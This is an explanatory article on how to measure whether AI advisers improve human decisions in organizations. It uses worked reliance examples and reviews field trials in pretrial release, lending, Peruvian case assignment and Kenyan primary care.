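# Whether AI advisers improve organizational decisions, and how to test it in the field

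## What it means for an AI adviser to improve a decision

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends or informs a decision, while a person or team, the decision-maker, keeps the final say. Banks, hospitals and retailers have used such systems for decades, at first as statistical formulas and now increasingly as language models such as ChatGPT. An adviser improves decisions if people decide better with it than they would have without it. This is different from how accurate the AI is in tests or how satisfied the staff who use it are.

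Advice comes in four main forms. A risk score is a number, such as the probability that a borrower will fail to repay, and leaves open what to do about it. A recommendation proposes a specific action. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which surveys 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes a robo-adviser that tracks an investor's portfolio and recommends rebalancing when the holdings drift too far from the investor's target. The investor can ignore it. A changeable default takes effect unless someone alters it, as when ordering software fills in a quantity that a store manager can correct. In a conversation with a language model, the decision-maker can ask for reasons, add facts or argue, and it may be hard to say afterwards exactly what the advice was. The form matters most when people are busy, because the software makes the decision if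 they ignore a default but not if they ignore a risk score.

### A thousand cases

Suppose a caseworker must answer yes or no in 1,000 cases, and the right answers later become known. The caseworker first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer. Both are right in 700 cases, only the caseworker in 100, only the AI in 150, and neither in 50. The caseworker's initial answers are therefore 80% accurate and the AI's are 85% accurate. Because there are only two possible answers, the caseworker and the AI agree when both are wrong as well as when both are right. They disagree in the other 250 cases, and the advice can change the caseworker's decision only in those.

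| | Cases | Person alone | AI alone | Person accepts the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements | Person accepts 80% of good corrections, 20% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Only the person right | 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Only the AI right | 150 | 0 | 150 | 90 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | | 800 | 850 | 830 | 900 |

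A caseworker who accepts the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, removes 90 errors and adds 60 per 1,000 cases. Accuracy is then 83%, better than the person alone (80%) and worse than the AI alone (85%). A caseworker who accepts 80% of the good corrections (AI right, person wrong) and 20% of the bad ones (AI wrong, person right) reaches 90%. If *a* is the share of good corrections accepted and *b* the share of bad ones, accuracy in per cent is 80 + 15*a* − 10*b*. When *a* and *b* are equal, this becomes 80 + 5*a*, so a caseworker who cannot tell good advice from bad will be right between 80% and 85% of the time, never more often than the AI alone.

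An override is a decision that departs from what the AI recommended or set by default. Counting overrides would barely separate these two caseworkers, because the one who scores 83% overrides the AI 100 times and the one who scores 90% does so 110 times. They differ more in which advice they reject. Overreliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been right. The first caseworker does this in 60 cases and the second in 20. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice when one's own judgement is wrong, which the first does in 60 cases and the second in 30. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the two ideas to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

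Papers define overreliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts any acceptance of incorrect advice. This includes the 50 cases in which the advice and the caseworker's unaided answer are both wrong, and raises the total for the caseworker at 83% from 60 to 110. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. This standard is more useful for judging an adviser, since the advice made no decision worse in those 50 cases. It requires knowing the unaided answer, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases by first answer, advice and final answer. It then derives relative AI-reliance, which measures acceptance of good corrections, and relative self-reliance, which measures resistance to bad ones. The caseworker at 90% would score 80% on each.

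The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. A health worker who acts on a wrong answer from a chatbot may give the wrong dose, and *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as the more serious failure for that reason. If each new error did twice the harm of each error removed, the 60% rule would leave clients worse off even though accuracy went up, because it removes 90 errors and adds 60.

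The shares in the example are invented but plausible. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people and an AI on 1,886 items, ranging from factual knowledge to spotting deception. The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9% of the items, compared with 10% in the example. Rejecting bad advice seems to be harder than accepting good advice. With one kind of assistance on items where the AI had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they accepted correct suggestions, not because they caught the AI's mistakes. The example may therefore be optimistic in assuming that the caseworker accepts only 20% of bad corrections.

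### Why an accurate adviser may not help

A second AI could also be right in 85% of cases, and so get the same score on an accuracy test, but err mostly where the caseworker errs. Of 1,000 cases, the caseworker and this AI would both be right in 780, only the caseworker in 20, only the AI in 70, and neither in 130. A caseworker who accepts 80% of good corrections and 20% of bad ones would then make the right decision in 85.2% of cases, compared with 90% with the first AI.

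*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the benefit of AI advice. In it, v(H) is the most that a person's own information can reduce the expected loss from a decision, and v(A,H) is the most that this information and the AI's signal can reduce it together. The AI's possible contribution is the difference, v(A,H) − v(H), which can be far smaller or far larger than the AI's value on its own. The realized benefit is this contribution minus a behavioural penalty, the loss from using the advice badly, so advice makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the contribution.

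One source of the penalty is what economists call correlation neglect, which here means treating the AI's opinion as fresh evidence when it rests on facts the person has already weighed. Suppose one patient in five has a disease, and a positive test multiplies the odds of disease by four. After a positive test, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to even, a probability of 50%. An AI that has seen only the same test result then also reports a raised risk. A doctor who counts this report as a second, independent finding multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%. The AI's report is accurate, but the probability is still 50%. Amin and colleagues show that correlation neglect can make extra information harmful on average, which cannot happen to an ideally rational decision-maker.

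Advice can also change how carefully people examine a case. The calculation for the 1,000 cases depends on the caseworker continuing to form an independent view, which may not happen. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

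### Randomization and the treatment effect

All of this makes the benefit hard to predict from the properties of the AI, so someone has to measure it. The difficulty is that in ordinary work each case goes through once, with the adviser or without it. Randomization gets round this by letting chance, in effect a coin toss, determine which cases, workers or offices have access. If there are enough of them, the two groups will be alike on average in difficulty, skill and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. A gap in outcomes too large for luck to explain must then come from the adviser. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome that access causes, and a trial estimates it as the mean outcome with access minus the mean outcome without. For the caseworkers above it would be 3 points in one case and 10 in the other. A field experiment is a randomized trial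 in people's normal work, with real cases and real consequences. (What to randomize is a problem in itself, partly because colleagues talk and the advice can spill over to people who are not supposed to have it.)

An average treatment effect can combine gains on some decisions with losses on others. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment from the 1990s in which 80 students flew simulated flights and responded to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them, and they knew that the aid could fail but the gauges could not. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average and students without it to 83.68, a treatment effect of about 5 events. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it stayed silent or gave a wrong prompt.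 If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the average benefit would have fallen to zero at a failure rate of roughly one event in five.

The treatment effect, as defined here, is the effect of *offering* advice, which people may not use. The *Management Science* survey describes an app that warns customers when it predicts that their bank balance is about to fall below zero. Many customers do nothing, though they have no reason to distrust the app. If an adviser raises accuracy by 10 points among those who consult it, and half of the staff do, offering it raises average accuracy by 5 points across all staff. An analyst can recover the 10-point effect by dividing 5 by one half, provided that the offer has no effect on people who ignore it.

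Comparing users with non-users does not isolate a tool's effect, because people choose whether to use it. In an experiment from the same survey, Chapkovski and colleagues studied trading apps with game-like rewards and found that 70% of the apparent effect on trading came from the kind of people who chose those apps. An organization will usually care about the effect of offering a tool anyway, because it can install a system but has much less say over whether people use it well.

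### Why simpler evidence misleads

A cheaper alternative to a trial is to compare decisions before and after launch. Say a bank's loan losses fall from 5% to 4% in the year after its officers get an AI adviser. The economy may have improved, or the bank may have retrained its officers for the launch. If the bank bought the system after an unusually bad year, the next year would probably have been better anyway. Attitudes to AI also change over time. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled two decades of experiments on consumers and found that aversion to AI had almost disappeared in the most recent years. A before-and-after comparison can't separate such changes from the adviser's effect, because it has no group working without the adviser over the same months.

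Users' own accounts are no more reliable. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a simulator study in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected warning signs that had never appeared. In Skitka's experiment, students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, which would have suggested healthy scepticism in a survey, yet they followed most of its wrong prompts. A review of 163 studies, summarized in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), found more favourable responses to AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour.

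### What the laboratory left open

Research on how people take advice from machines has produced three findings that are hard to reconcile. The oldest is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other information. It causes errors of commission, when people act on a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, when they miss something because the aid gave no prompt. In Skitka's study, students with an aid followed 3.92 of 6 wrong prompts on average and missed 2.44 of the 6 events for which the aid gave no prompt. Students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of those events. Experience only partly protects against this bias. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites, radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions.

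Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found people making the opposite mistake. In their first study, 361 participants used real admissions data to forecast how well business students had done, then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their pay. Before choosing, they were randomly assigned to see the model's results, their own, both or neither. Seeing the model perform, and therefore sometimes err, made people less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform the human forecasts, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The human forecasts contained 15% to 97% more error than the model's, depending on the task.

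*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), by contrast, found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. In the experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth), and could then revise their guesses. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from other people. The study measured weight on advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who moves from 143 to 152 pounds has given the advice a weight of 0.45. Weight on advice averaged 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. When the team asked 119 researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment on romantic attraction, they expected people to give less weight to the algorithm's advice.

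The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues measured reactions before anyone had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not yet seen the model perform did not shun it either. Preferences also depended on whose estimate was the alternative. Given the choice, 88% preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Expertise mattered as well. A group of 70 US national security professionals heavily discounted all advice, whatever its label, and ended up less accurate than lay people who had received the algorithm's advice.

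An organization that deploys an adviser combines these conditions in a way that none of the experiments did. Its decision-makers are often experts, they weigh the advice against their own judgement, and over months they see the adviser make mistakes. It is unknown whether they will rely on it too much or too little. Even knowing that would not be enough to tell whether the adviser improves decisions. Weight on advice and willingness to choose an algorithm measure how much advice people accept, but in the 1,000 cases the larger gains came from accepting the right advice.

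Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. On average, though, they did worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. Results varied enormously between experiments, and even this many pooled studies do not establish how AI affects organizational performance. Zehnle and colleagues found that effects shrank as studies became more realistic, which is another reason for caution about laboratory results. Realistic tests are still less common. Of the 39 papers in the *Management Science* issue, 14 used experiments with paid participants and 8 used field experiments.

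## Comparing the person, the AI and the two together

A trial of an AI adviser can have up to three arms. People decide alone in the first and with the AI's advice in the second. In the third, the AI's output takes effect without anyone reviewing it. Comparing people with and without advice measures the adviser's treatment effect. Comparing advised people with the AI alone shows whether the person adds anything. Comparing the person alone with the AI alone shows which should decide if only one can.

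Complementarity means that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, so a test of it needs all three arms (the person, the AI and the two together) or a substitute for the missing one. In the 1,000 cases described earlier, the caseworker who reached 90% with the AI did better than either alone. The one who reached 83% did better than when working alone but worse than the AI alone. An organization that compared the 83% only with the caseworker's own score would call the adviser a success, while one that compared it only with the AI's score might conclude that it should remove the caseworker.

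Many trials compare only two arms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared algorithmic and human underwriting in a randomized experiment in car lending. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, so the algorithm's advantage came from the other loans. The experiment is good evidence about whether a person or an algorithm should decide alone, but it did not test how well the underwriters would have done with the algorithm's advice.

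*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice in which a human adviser also took part. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the human's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice, and customers followed it more often, especially for riskier investments. Because the benefit came from customers' trust rather than better advice, a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed it.

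### Why the AI-alone arm is usually missing

Few organizations will let an AI make consequential decisions unsupervised just for an experiment. The law may require a person to decide, and Imai (2025), in a talk on *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, adds that people may want to hold a human accountable rather than an AI. An organization can still run the AI on every case and record its recommendation, even when the decision-maker does not see it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment. This shows what the AI would have decided in each case, but not always how that decision would have turned out.

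Researchers can sometimes calculate what rejected advice would have achieved. If an investor ignores a robo-adviser's recommendation to rebalance, for example, they can use market prices to work out what following it would have earned. Bianchi and Brière, whose study the special issue summarizes, could therefore estimate the cost of leaving the final decision to the investor instead of automating it, and found it very small.

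In lending, by contrast, the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering the Source of Evaluation Bias in Micro-Lending*, studied an Asian platform that received about 311,200 applications between January 2015 and September 2017. Staff rejected 56% of them, and the records cannot show how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid.

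An analyst could estimate how the rejected applicants would have repaid from the records of similar applicants who got loans. But the staff may have rejected people for reasons missing from the data, such as evasive answers on the telephone. The rejected applicants would then be riskier than they look on paper, and an AI that would have approved them would seem better than it is.

The platform in Hu and colleagues' study avoided this problem by approving every applicant for a period, which revealed how well people whom staff would normally have rejected repaid their loans. This works well for small loans (the average was about $450) if the lender can afford the losses, but a court could not release every defendant for the sake of an evaluation.

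Another approach is to estimate the missing outcomes. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected more soft information, meaning impressions and facts that do not fit into a database. To estimate the profit that the AI's own decisions would have earned, the study assumed that a borrower would be equally likely to default under the AI's terms and the officer's, although a larger loan or a higher interest rate can itself cause a default.

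### Comparing errors without seeing all of them

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) showed that a trial can avoid such assumptions even if it randomizes only access to the advice. Its example is a judge who decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A false negative is releasing someone on a signature who then commits a crime. A false positive is demanding cash from someone who would have committed no crime if released on a signature. The court can count false negatives but not false positives, because it can't observe what a person told to post cash would have done if released on a signature.

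Suppose chance divides 2,000 cases equally, and the judge sees the AI's advice in one half. The numbers here are invented.

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on signature, then rearrested (false negative) | 170 | 150 | −20 |
| Released on signature, not rearrested | 580 | 570 | −10 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 280 | +30 |
| – would have been rearrested | unknown | unknown | +20 |
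| – would not have been rearrested (false positive) | unknown | unknown | +10 |

The bottom two differences follow from the randomization, which gives each group about the same number, *N*, of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released 580 of them without advice and 570 with it, and demanded cash from the rest. There are therefore *N* − 580 false positives without advice and *N* − 570 with it, a difference of 10 whatever *N* is.

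Advice therefore removed 20 false negatives and added 10 false positives, a net improvement of 10 decisions per 1,000. If a false positive does ℓ times as much harm as a false negative, the change in total harm is −20 + 10ℓ. The advice helps when ℓ is below 2 and does damage when it is above 2. In general, the change is the difference in false negatives plus ℓ times the *fall* in correct releases. (The version of the paper that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2025 prints one line of this derivation with the sign reversed, but the theorem that follows is correct.)

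The method assumes that the advice affects outcomes only through the judge's decision. If the judge told people that a computer had rated them dangerous, and this changed how they behaved, the calculation would fail. The method also assumes that advice on one case does not affect the judge's decisions on others.

Another limitation is that the method treats cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended after release on a signature. Some people pay the bail and offend anyway, so the "correct" decision did not prevent the offense. Separating them from people whom bail would have stopped requires knowing what each person would do under both decisions, which takes stronger assumptions.

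### The pretrial trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The adviser was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that uses age and nine facts about criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature release or cash bail. The trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw the PSA in each case, and the same judge decided cases with and without it. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

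| | Judge without PSA (943 cases) | Judge with PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both for signature release | 510 | 543 |
| Both for cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge releases, PSA recommends cash | 195 | 162 |
| Judge demands cash, PSA recommends release | 89 | 70 |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and 76% after seeing it. The advice hardly changed how often the judge demanded cash, which was in 25.2% of cases without it and 25.6% with it. It also did not make the decisions detectably more accurate. The changes in false negatives, false positives and total errors were all statistically insignificant, both overall and for men, women, white and non-white people separately.

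The trial had no arm in which the PSA decided alone, but we can infer much about how it would have done from the counts. As in the 1,000 cases, the judge and the PSA can differ in accuracy only where they disagree. In the 195 cases where the judge released someone against the PSA's recommendation, the court could see what happened next. Each person who was not rearrested is a false positive that the PSA would have caused. In the 89 cases where the judge demanded cash and the PSA did not, the outcome after a signature release is unknown. An analyst can calculate the result twice, first as if none of the 89 people would have been rearrested and then as if all of them would.

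If a quarter of the 195 were rearrested, the PSA would have caused 146 false positives that the judge avoided. A quarter is the rearrest rate in the whole sample and may be too low for people classified as risky by the PSA. Even if all 89 of the judge's additional bail decisions were unnecessary, the PSA would have produced 57 more false positives. By this rough calculation, the PSA has more false positives than the judge unless over 54% of the 195 were rearrested. The full method narrows the range by using both arms. When the judge saw the PSA, the judge demanded cash against its recommendation in only 70 cases, so that arm has fewer unknown outcomes.

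The PSA alone had a substantially higher rate of false positives than the judge. The team compared the two with the harm of a false positive set at 0.01 to 100 times that of a false negative. For new crimes of any kind, the judge was clearly better at weights of 1.78 and above, and neither was clearly better at lower weights. The team also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and its recommendations would also have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and neither it nor the PSA had access to what the judge heard in court.

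Even if the PSA alone is worse than the judge, it could still be useful in some cases. The best rule the team found would show it only for people with a flag for violence and relatively high scores on the other two risks. This would reduce the judge's error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

The results are fairly convincing evidence against replacing this judge with this formula, but weaker evidence about the value of advice in general. They come from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. They also concern a single judge, who saw the PSA in some cases and not in others. If the judge applied lessons from the PSA to cases without it, the comparison would understate the PSA's effect. An earlier analysis of the trial found no sign of such spillovers, but Wang and Baiocchi point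 out that its test may have been too weak to detect them. They also caution that useful advice can produce a null result if it reaches people in an unhelpful form.

### Loan evaluations with all three comparisons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang et al., 2025) compares evaluations of loan applications by people alone, by an algorithm alone and by both together in a real lending business. It tests four conditions, in which evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and did or did not see the algorithm's rationale. In all four, joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, a result called complementarity.

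The improvement came from a small number of cases. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), co-author Tian Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and following it was usually sensible. An evaluator who never disagrees with the algorithm adds nothing to it. However, evaluators who disagreed too often made the decisions worse. Large differences between the evaluators' judgement and the algorithm's led to more disagreement but not to better joint decisions.

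Disagreeing with the algorithm was most useful when its rating seemed to conflict with the factors it highlighted, for instance when it rated an applicant as risky but the factors looked reassuring. Showing evaluators the rationale helped them notice these conflicts. They did not override the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to override. As a result, they turned away fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who later defaulted.

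*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a similar experiment with a large Asian microloan company, where complementarity was harder to obtain. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, loans defaulted significantly less often than under the machine alone. Having both seems to have made them actively reconsider cases and connect details they had overlooked. The default rate is a less complete measure than the two kinds of error in Wang and colleagues' study, because a lender can also reduce defaults by rejecting more people.

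LendingClub, a US lender, randomly selects some borrowers for verification by human reviewers after an algorithm has assessed them, which allows a comparison of the algorithm with and without human review. *Second Opinions* found that reviewed borrowers were charged higher interest rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The reviewers' increases predicted who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's prediction. A higher rate can itself make a loan harder to repay, but the study attributes the result to reviewers noticing risks that the algorithm had missed.

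These three studies suggest that people can improve on an accurate lending algorithm, but that this depends on what they can see. Just adding a reviewer would not have been enough at the microloan company.

### Replacing managers in Peru

Sometimes people know things that the data leave out, and decisions get worse without them. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studies Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers assign cases against polluting firms to legal analysts. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and hired dozens of temporary analysts. It also built an algorithm that assigned cases to maximize the number completed within each analyst's capacity, taking into account complexity and legal deadlines.

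The final sample had 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The algorithm first drew up a list of cases for each analyst. Then 56 analysts were randomly assigned to keep their lists. The agency deleted the lists of the other 39 and had managers distribute those cases among the 39 as they saw fit. Both groups' cases therefore came from the same pool.

By the end of the year, analysts had completed 44.1% of the cases in the managers' arm and 37.8% in the algorithm's. After adjusting for the characteristics of cases and analysts, the researchers estimate that the algorithm reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. This estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers reshuffled the assignment of analysts 1,000 times, about 7% of the reshuffles produced a difference at least this large. Without the adjustments, the estimate is 4.3 points and not significant.

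Managers probably did better because they matched difficult cases to analysts who could handle them. When managers assigned cases, experienced analysts were 15 points more likely than others to receive a complex one, compared with 3 points under the algorithm. The algorithm's disadvantage was almost entirely in complex cases. Managers knew from daily contact who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, and the algorithm had no data on either. This may be why an algorithm did worse than people here but better in car lending, where more of the relevant information may be on file.

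Two features of the trial could have favored the managers. They had fewer analysts than usual to assign, so they had more time to think about each. The agency also cancelled some lists before the work began, removing 7 of the 46 in the managers' arm and 2 of the 58 in the algorithm's. The remaining groups were similar in age, experience and caseload, which makes serious bias less likely but does not rule it out.

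More importantly, this test compared the person alone with the algorithm alone. No manager received the algorithm's list as a suggestion to correct, so the 5-point loss is not evidence that algorithmic *advice* would have harmed the agency. The trial did include one form of advice. A random selection of cases carried a suggested completion date, which analysts could ignore. These dates raised timely completion by about 4 points, an effect again significant only at the 10% level and only after adjustment. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of the same analyst's other cases, which had no suggested date.

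### The dispute over the benchmark

The most influential summary of research on whether people and AI do better together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pooled 370 results from 74 studies that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The losses were in decision tasks, while results for creating content were more favourable. *AutoAnalysis*, the team's later synthesis on generative AI, also reported a negative average.

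Whether this is bad news depends on the organization's options. If it could lawfully let the AI decide alone, it should compare the pair with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, because if the pair does worse than the AI alone, the organization is paying for human involvement that makes decisions worse. In Dane County the choice was between a judge with advice and a judge without it. An adviser that raised a judge's accuracy from 80% to 83% would be worth having there, even if the AI alone could reach 85%.

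Random error also tends to raise the benchmark, because the benchmark is the higher of the person's and the AI's measured scores. If both are truly right 80% of the time, one may score 82% by luck, and the combination then has to beat 82%. This matters most in small experiments, where scores vary more by chance.

An organization can also divide cases between the person and the AI instead of having them work together on each one. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but additional information about the patient did. In their analysis, the best arrangement assigned most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

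Another objection is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 studies. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 studies included conditions with such feedback.

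In results without feedback, the person and the AI together scored 0.17 standard deviations below the better of the two alone, and in results with feedback they scored 0.12 above. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its advice: 0.31 below without feedback and 0.30 above with it. The last figure rests on only 24 results and is uncertain. None of the studies randomized feedback, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues make a plausible case that the 2024 average understates what people could achieve with practice, but experiments that vary feedback directly are needed to establish this.

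Feedback of this kind is also scarce in the jobs where organizations want to use advisers. A loan officer learns months later which approved borrowers defaulted, and never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. An officer who wrongly overrides the AI to reject someone therefore sees no evidence of the mistake, so the selective-labels problem affects decision-makers as well as researchers.

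## Choosing an outcome that shows whether decisions got better

A trial also needs an outcome to measure. In the 1,000 cases described earlier, the right answers eventually became known, but most organizations never learn the right answer for every case. A clinic, for example, does not learn the true cause of every fever. Researchers therefore judge decisions by a substitute measure, and trials of AI advisers have used four kinds.

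The easiest outcome to measure is agreement with the AI, because the software records it automatically. Agreement shows whether people use the advice, but not whether the advice improves their decisions. In Dane County, seeing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) brought the judge's decisions closer to its recommendations but did not make those decisions detectably more accurate.

Experts can instead rate the quality of each decision, usually by reading the file afterwards, which doctors call chart review. These ratings are process measures, meaning they assess how someone decided, for instance whether a clinician ordered the right test. Strict outcome measures track what happened next to the organization or the person affected, such as whether the patient recovered or the borrower repaid. Researchers can also ask users whether the adviser helped. *Beyond Adoption Intention* (2026), a survey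 of business analytics software users, measured decision quality this way and cautions that users' impressions may not correspond to better results.

Process measures are quicker to collect and are available for every case. Of the 11 studies reviewed in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, eight measured effects on clinicians and five measured effects on patients. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, concludes that AI advisers clearly alter clinicians' behaviour but finds much less evidence that they affect patients.

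### Two studies of one tool in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, practitioners with three years of training who diagnose and prescribe on their own. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks the electronic record as the officer fills it in. A green mark means the tool found no problems. A yellow bell signals advice that the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can still leave the plan unchanged.

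From 30 January to 18 April, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. (The two groups in the paper's table add up to 39,579.) OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and rated them on a five-point scale, with a score of 1 or 2 counting as an error. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about a tool.

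Once Penda had spent a first month adjusting the software, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. According to the paper, the tool averted one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 57% to 49%.

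Clinicians' opinions were even more favourable. Everyone with the tool who answered a survey said it improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial. However, only 36 of the 57 answered.

Penda also measured agreement with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's final response was still a red alert. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate their rate too. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. But Penda's managers had coached clinicians on this number and shown them how they ranked against their peers, so some of the fall may reflect clinicians learning what to write to clear an alert.

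Patients' own reports showed no clear difference between the groups. In follow-up calls about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. Chance could easily explain that gap, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

Four days after the rollout ended, Penda's clinics began enrolling patients in a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The earlier rollout had also assigned clinicians at random, and the tool was almost identical, so the two studies differ mainly in what they measured. Penda also promoted the tool less in the trial, which added no incentives to use it.

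A trial's primary outcome is the one measure its main conclusion is based on. In this trial, it was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a life-threatening event or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew whether the clinician had used the AI.

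Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the AI. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

There were more failures with the AI, yet the adjusted estimate favours it, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, compared with 90 of 675 at Pipeline. If Kawangware's patients were more likely to need further care for unrelated reasons, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it is. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within clinics. This is a sensible method, but the apparent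 benefit then depends on a statistical model, and it is not statistically significant anyway. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR republished by Michigan Public, reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure is the fall in the adjusted odds, and the number of failures was slightly higher with the AI.

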